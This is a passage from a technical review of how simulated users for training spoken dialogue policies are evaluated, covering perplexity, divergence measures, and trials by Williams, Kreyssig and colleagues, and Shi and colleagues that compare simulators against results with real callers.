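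These measures can rank the same simulators differently. Georgila and colleagues fitted a linear feature model and several n-gram models to 1,683 Communicator dialogues. The linear model had the lowest perplexity and most often reproduced a caller's whole turn, but the longer n-grams had better precision and recall for the individual acts within a turn. They also built n-grams that accounted for whether a slot was already filled and confirmed. These always had worse perplexity than ordinary n-grams of the same length, but the shorter ones reproduced more of the callers' turns.

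### Comparing whole dialogues

A policy has to cope with everything callers do, so Schatzmann and colleagues also generated 150 dialogues with each simulated user and compared their statistics with those of real calls. They looked at the length of dialogues and turns, the frequency of each kind of dialogue act, how often users answered a request, and how often they completed a booking. They could not obtain the four original Communicator systems, so the simulated users talked to a new dialogue manager that behaved like an average of the four. As the target, they used the range of these statistics across the four real systems.

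The Pietquin user's dialogues were, on average, within two turns of the length of real ones, but all three simulated users varied too little in how long they talked. Simulated calls were fairly realistic at the start, when the user gives the flight details, but less so later, when real callers changed their bookings. The simulated users also made special requests, such as for a window seat, too rarely.

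A simulator can easily match such statistics without being realistic. Schatzmann and colleagues pointed out that if real calls last n turns on average, a simulated user that always hangs up after n turns gets a perfect score for average length. They therefore recommended using many statistics together, and warned that even matching all of them does not guarantee realism.

For their music player, Rieser and Lemon used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which summarises the difference between two sets of frequencies as one number. If people (P) answer a question 80 per cent of the time and stay silent otherwise, and a simulated user (Q) does each half the time, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. Swapping P and Q gives 0.22, so some researchers average the two. Pietquin and Hastie object that the divergence has no upper limit, which makes it hard to rank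 simulators with, and that it needs correct estimates of both distributions, while the data usually provide only counts. It also ignores the order of acts unless it is calculated for sequences.

### Replies to something no caller has heard

A more basic problem affects every measure that compares a simulated user with an existing corpus. The overall frequency of a user act u is an average over the system acts a that came before it:

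P(u) = Σₐ P(a) P(u | a)

If the recorded systems never performed an act, its probability P(a) is zero and its term drops out. The simulated user's reply to that act therefore doesn't affect the frequencies, precision, recall or perplexity.

Suppose the old system spent half its turns requesting a slot and half confirming one explicitly. After a request, callers gave the value 90 per cent of the time and were otherwise silent. After a confirmation, 80 per cent said yes, 10 per cent said no and 10 per cent were silent. Overall, 45 per cent of replies gave a value, 40 per cent were "yes", 5 per cent were "no" and 10 per cent were silence.

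A learning program now tries a bare implicit confirmation, which the old system never used. For system acts missing from the training data, Schatzmann and colleagues had the bigram user fall back on the overall frequency of each user act. This simulated user stays silent after 10 per cent of the bare confirmations, while real callers might stay silent after 80 per cent because they have heard no question. Even if a policy used only bare confirmations, it would get replies in the same proportions as the corpus. The divergence would be zero, although the replies would not depend on what the system had said.

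Perplexity on held-out calls measures how well a simulator generalises to new callers. It doesn't measure how well the simulator generalises to new system behaviour, which a learned policy also requires, because the held-out calls come from the same systems as the rest of the corpus. This may explain why Pietquin and Hastie write that perplexity on held-out data can measure generalisation but list it as not doing so in their summary table.

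Inverse reinforcement learning has been proposed as a different basis for the simulated user. It starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that this behaviour would maximise. For callers, this would mean estimating what they are trying to achieve. A simulated user that pursued the same reward could adapt when the system changed, as a person does. Estimating the reward is difficult because infinitely many rewards are consistent with any behaviour, and because callers differ from one another and make mistakes. Chandramohan and colleagues built a simulator this way in 2011, but it had no user goal, and they did not use it to train a policy.

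### Comparing scores

Williams (2007), in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, argued that the only purpose of a simulated user is to predict how well a system will perform with people, so he didn't try to define realism. He scored each real and each simulated dialogue with the designer's own reward function and compared the two sets of scores.

Let F₀(x) be the share of the N₀ real dialogues that score below x, counting those that score exactly x as a half, and F₁(x) the same share among simulated dialogues. The normalised Cramér–von Mises divergence is

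D = α √( Σ (F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ))² ), with α = √( 12N₀ / (4N₀² − 1) ),

where the sum runs over the real scores xᵢ. It lies between 0, for a perfect match, and 1.

As an example, four real calls score −5, 11, 14 and 16, and four simulated calls score 14, 15, 16 and 17.

| Real score | F₀ | F₁ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 14 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
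| 16 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The squared differences add up to 0.469 and α is 0.873, so D is 0.60. The simulated calls are clearly too successful.

Williams tried the method on a telephone dialler at AT&T that connected callers to any of about 30,000 employees. He chose it because live callers suffered the consequences if it failed. The system gained 20 points for a correct connection and lost 20 for a wrong one, 5 if the caller hung up after the first turn, and 1 for every system turn. He had 468 calls from 40 people and held out 148 as a test set, using callers who did not appear in the remaining calls.

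He wrote one simulated user by hand, and it always answered the question and never hung up. He based the other on counts of what callers had done at each prompt. When asked for a name, for instance, 69 per cent gave a first and last name, 15 per cent said something the system could not process, and 9 per cent hung up. He ran each simulated user both with perfect speech recognition and with recognition errors and confidence scores modelled on the recorded calls. The table gives the divergence from the test calls.

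| Simulated user | No recognition errors | Realistic recognition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, always cooperative | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Estimated from recorded calls | 0.21 | 0.067 |

Realistic errors improved the prediction about as much as realistic behaviour did, and combining them improved it far more than either alone. The best simulator's divergence was smaller than that between the test calls and the other real calls (0.098), so it was as accurate as this sample could show. Williams calculated that, with 100 real dialogues, two simulators' results must differ by about 0.09 to rank them with 95 per cent confidence, so the order of the two middle results, 0.20 and 0.21, is uncertain.

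Two sets of dialogues can have the same scores and still differ. With these rewards, a dialogue that ends in a wrong connection after five turns and one in which the caller hangs up after twenty both score −25. Williams accepted this because a designer who gives two outcomes the same score has declared them equally bad.

His other reservation, which matters more for training, is that the method needs real calls to the system in question, and a newly learned policy has none. He expected a simulator that predicts one system's performance well to also do better on a new system, other things being equal, but he trained no policy to test this. A low divergence means a small level gap for one policy, but Simulator B in the first section had no level gap for the explicit policy and still selected the wrong policy.

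### Asking human judges

In *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, Ai and Litman (2008) checked the automatic measures against people's opinions by having judges rate three sets of simulated dialogues between a student and a tutoring system. The judges had difficulty agreeing on the quality of a dialogue. Pietquin and Hastie report that a statistical model that learned to rank dialogues from automatic measures still reproduced the judges' preferences well, but they doubt that such a model would carry over to another task.

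A judge who reads a dialogue also sees only how natural it looks, not whether the simulated user prepares a policy for real callers. Finding that out requires training policies on several simulators and having people use them.

### A neural simulator against an agenda-based one

In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) compared two simulators by testing the policies trained on each. They considered this the only fair comparison because the agenda-based simulator was designed for training policies, while simulators that learn from a corpus do well on measures of resemblance to real users because they are trained on the same or similar measures.

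Their neural user learned from 1,609 dialogues in which people asked a spoken system for restaurants. At each turn, the simulator lists yes-or-no features of the situation: what the system has just done, which requests are still open, which slots the system has got wrong, and which constraints the user has. A recurrent neural network reads the lists from all the turns so far, one by one, and keeps a running summary. A second network then produces the user's reply word by word, choosing at random among the likely words so the user does not always react in the same way.

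Kreyssig and colleagues also improved on the usual way of inferring goals. In one example, a caller asks for Eritrean food in the south, learns that there is none, switches to Spanish and finally adds that it should be cheap. Earlier simulators based on this corpus assigned the final goal to the whole call, so they learned from a caller whose goal was Spanish food but who asked for Eritrean. Kreyssig and colleagues worked backwards from the last turn and copied each constraint to earlier turns unless the caller had given another value there. With this method, the goal is cheap Eritrean food from the start and changes to Spanish only when the system finds nothing. In training, the neural user also changes its goal when the system finds nothing.

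They trained five policies on each simulator with GP-Sarsa and tested them on both. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Trained on | Training dialogues | Tested on neural user | Tested on agenda-based user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural user | 1,000 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Neural user | 4,000 | 96.6 | 94.0 |
| Agenda-based user | 1,000 | 42.3 | 98.4 |
| Agenda-based user | 4,000 | 45.5 | 99.5 |

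The policies trained on the neural user succeeded with both simulated users, while those trained on the agenda-based user failed more than half the time with the neural user. Longer training on the neural user lowered success with the agenda-based user from 97.3 to 94.0 per cent, and success fell for all five policies. Kreyssig and colleagues suspected that the policies were learning to exploit flaws in the neural user.

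For the trial with real users, the researchers chose two policies trained on each simulator, the one that performed best with the neural simulator and the one that performed best with the agenda-based simulator. They randomly assigned callers from Mechanical Turk to the four policies and collected 250 dialogues with each policy.

| Trained on | Chosen for its result on | Success in that test (%) | Success with people (%) | Reward with people |
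|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural user | Neural user | 98.0 | 91.8 | 13.4 |
| Neural user | Agenda-based user | 99.9 | 93.4 | 13.8 |
| Agenda-based user | Neural user | 71.5 | 90.0 | 13.3 |
| Agenda-based user | Agenda-based user | 99.9 | 88.5 | 13.1 |

Both policies trained on the neural user simulator did better with people than either of the other two. Kreyssig and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the number of people. Taken together, the neural-trained policies led by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 6.9 if all the dialogues were independent. The advantage is plausible but just short of statistical significance.

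The cross-simulator test correctly predicted the direction of this difference but greatly overestimated its size. One agenda-trained policy succeeded in 71.5 per cent of dialogues with the neural user simulator and 90 per cent with people. Part of the gap arose because people received only goals that the system could satisfy.

In each pair, the policy chosen for its results on the other simulator did better with real users than the one chosen for its results on the simulator it was trained on. Kreyssig and colleagues took this as further evidence of over-fitting. However, the differences are only about 1.5 points, well within chance for 250 dialogues per policy, and the two policies trained on the neural simulator also differed in how long they were trained.

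The trial cannot show which property of the neural user helped, because this simulator differed from the agenda-based user in its learned behaviour, its variety and its output. It produced sentences, which the system had to interpret and could misinterpret, while the agenda-based user supplied dialogue acts.

### Six simulators compared

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, varied some of these properties separately. They built six simulated users for finding and booking restaurants, based on 1,310 written dialogues from the MultiWOZ corpus. Three chose their next act using an agenda with hand-written rules and probabilities, while the other three used a neural network trained on the corpus.

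The simulated users also differed in how they turned a dialogue act into words. Two filled in human-written templates, two retrieved an utterance from the corpus that had served the same purpose in a similar context, and one generated sentences with a neural network. The sixth was an end-to-end model, in which the same network tracked the conversation and generated the words.

The researchers trained one dialogue system on each simulated user, with the same learning method and reward, and had 100 people from Mechanical Turk test each system. The testers said whether the system had solved their problem, and a partial solution counted as half. Ten volunteers separately read dialogues between the simulated users and a rule-based system and rated the simulated users.

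| Simulated user in training | Readers' overall rating | Success with the training user (%) | Average success with all six users (%) | Problems solved for people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 ± 6 |
| Agenda, retrieval | 3.74 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 90.6 ± 5 |
| Agenda, generation | 3.36 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 90.4 ± 5 |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 ± 7 |
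| Learned, retrieval | 4.01 | 96.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 ± 5 |
| Learned, end-to-end | 2.64 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 60.7 ± 6 |

The figures after ± are 95 per cent confidence limits. The system that people rated best came fifth of six in the same-simulator test. The system trained with the simulated user that readers liked most came fifth with people.

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation with the order that people gave was 0.14 for success with the training user, −0.09 for the readers' rating and 0.83 for average success with all six users. With only six systems, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so even 0.83 is only suggestive.

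Low perplexity did not predict good results with real users either (rank correlation −0.26). Shi and colleagues measured perplexity by training a simple language model on the simulated users' sentences and testing it on real users' sentences. The simulated users whose wording came from retrieval had the highest perplexity, although they had the largest vocabularies and readers found them the most varied. Across the six simulated users, perplexity correlated strongly with readers' ratings of diversity (0.95), so choosing the simulator with the lowest perplexity would have tended to favor a monotonous one.

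The cross-simulator test again exaggerated the differences. Systems trained on the learned users succeeded in 20 to 36 per cent of dialogues with agenda-based users, but solved 61 to 82 per cent of people's problems. Testing with a single other simulator could also rank systems wrongly. With the learned retrieval user, the system trained on learned behaviour with templates scored slightly higher than the one trained on the agenda with generation (97.5 against 96.5 per cent), but with people it scored much lower (78.1 against 90.4 per cent).

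People's ratings also have weaknesses. All six systems used the same sentence templates, yet ratings of how natural they sounded ranged from 3.59 to 4.33 and roughly followed how well each system worked. It is also not known how much a second training run would have changed the results. In the experiment by Kreyssig and colleagues, the best of five agenda-trained policies succeeded in 71.5 per cent of dialogues with the neural user, while the average for all five was 45.5 per cent.

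### The properties one by one

**Goal consistency.** In Shi's experiment, readers rated the end-to-end simulator 3.18 for adherence to its goal and each of the other five at least 4.58. The system trained with the end-to-end simulator was by far the worst, but that simulator was also the least coherent, so straying from its goal may not have been the cause. Frampton's n-gram simulated users had no goals, and his better policy still did well with people, though it only had to fill and confirm three slots. A consistent goal probably matters more when the user has to weigh alternatives or give something up.

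**Realistic cooperativeness.** Williams could better predict his system's score with live callers when the simulated user sometimes hung up or gave unusable answers, as those callers did, but he didn't train a policy on either version of the simulated user. In *Cooperative User Models in Statistical Dialog Simulators*, González, Quarteroni and colleagues added cooperativeness to a simulator and found that it directly affected the task completion rate in simulation. No trial described here trained policies on simulated users that differed only in cooperativeness and then tested those policies with people. In the Wizard-of-Oz trial, the simulated user was less helpful than people were, but the learned policy still beat a weak competitor.

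**Variety of behaviour.** Shi and colleagues attribute the success of the agenda-based retrieval user to its varied language. The system trained with it solved 9 percentage points more of people's problems than the one trained with templates, a difference that is just significant taken alone. However, the agenda-based user that generated its sentences did equally well with the smallest vocabulary of the six. Both users' wording came from real people's sentences. The retrieval user with learned behaviour also did better than its template counterpart, though not significantly. Training on realistic phrasing may therefore have mattered more than variety. Ai and colleagues' results with a restricted random student suggest that variety of acts helps, but those results come only from tests with other simulated students.

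**Coverage of rare states.** Systems trained on agenda-based users generally did better with people than those trained on learned users. Shi and colleagues looked for the reason in how often the simulated users produced each user act. The learned users seldom asked whether anything else was on offer, while the agenda had a rule for this question, so systems trained on learned users were badly prepared when people asked it. This is the most specific explanation in either study, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by making the learned users ask more often. The agenda's advantage also depends heavily on the comparison with the end-to-end user. When both kinds of user used templates, the agenda led by only 3.3 points, which is not significant, and when both used retrieval, it led by 8.3.

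The same researchers also made their simulated users less typical by changing the mix of goals. In the corpus, two thirds of the goals were to get information about a restaurant and one third were to make a reservation, and early training runs favoured the more common kind. They added reservation goals until the two kinds were equally frequent. They made this change in all six simulated users, so its effect on results with real users is unknown.

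**Realistic errors.** Williams's table gives the best evidence from real users that realistic errors matter, but again for prediction rather than training. The evidence that high noise helps training comes from tests with simulated users. Kreyssig and colleagues argue that errors should be simulated at the level of words, because a recogniser confuses expressions that sound alike, whatever they mean. An error model that works on dialogue acts has no information about sound. They did not compare word-level error models with those that work on dialogue acts.

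The two trials gave opposite results on whether fitting a simulator's parameters to data helps. In Kreyssig and colleagues' trial, a neural simulator that had learned its behaviour from a corpus trained slightly better policies than a hand-written agenda-based one. In Shi and colleagues' trial, the agenda-based simulator did better. The corpora may explain part of this difference. Kreyssig's came from people talking to a dialogue system, including many who had to change their goal. Shi's was MultiWOZ, in which a person played the system. Shi and colleagues describe that data as relatively clean, so a network had less chance to learn what users do when a conversation goes badly. Fitting a simulator to data seems to help only to the extent that the data contain the situations the policy will encounter.

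**Natural-language output.** Kreyssig and colleagues give two further reasons for simulating sentences, both practical. The corpus needs less annotation, and developers can train a policy together with components that read text directly. Neither trial shows whether simulating sentences improves results with real users, because Kreyssig's did not isolate that effect and all of Shi's simulators produced sentences. Shi's trial does suggest that, among such simulators, real people's wording is better training material than templates.

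| Property | Source of the evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Goal consistency | People, in one case with other possible causes; other simulators | The user that strayed most from its goal trained the worst system, but users without goals trained a usable policy for a simple task |
| Realistic cooperativeness | People for predicting scores; other simulators for training | Better forecasts with live callers, effect on learned policies untested with people |
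| Variety of behaviour | People, mixed; other simulators | Varied wording went with good results, but so did a small vocabulary |
| Coverage of rare states | People, by inference; other simulators | Systems did worse if their simulated users seldom asked for alternatives |
| Realistic errors | People for predicting scores; other simulators for training | As important as realistic behaviour for forecasts |
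| Parameters fitted to data | People, conflicting | Slightly better than an agenda in one trial, worse in the other |
| Natural-language output | Argument alone for sentences over acts; people for the source of the wording | Wording from real people did better than templates with an agenda |

Language models can now simulate users who vary their wording and keep a consistent goal, without a corpus from the task. Zhou and colleagues found these simulated users too cooperative when used to test systems. But a simulated user that is too easy for every system can still be used to train a good system, so their result doesn't establish how agents trained on such users would perform with people.
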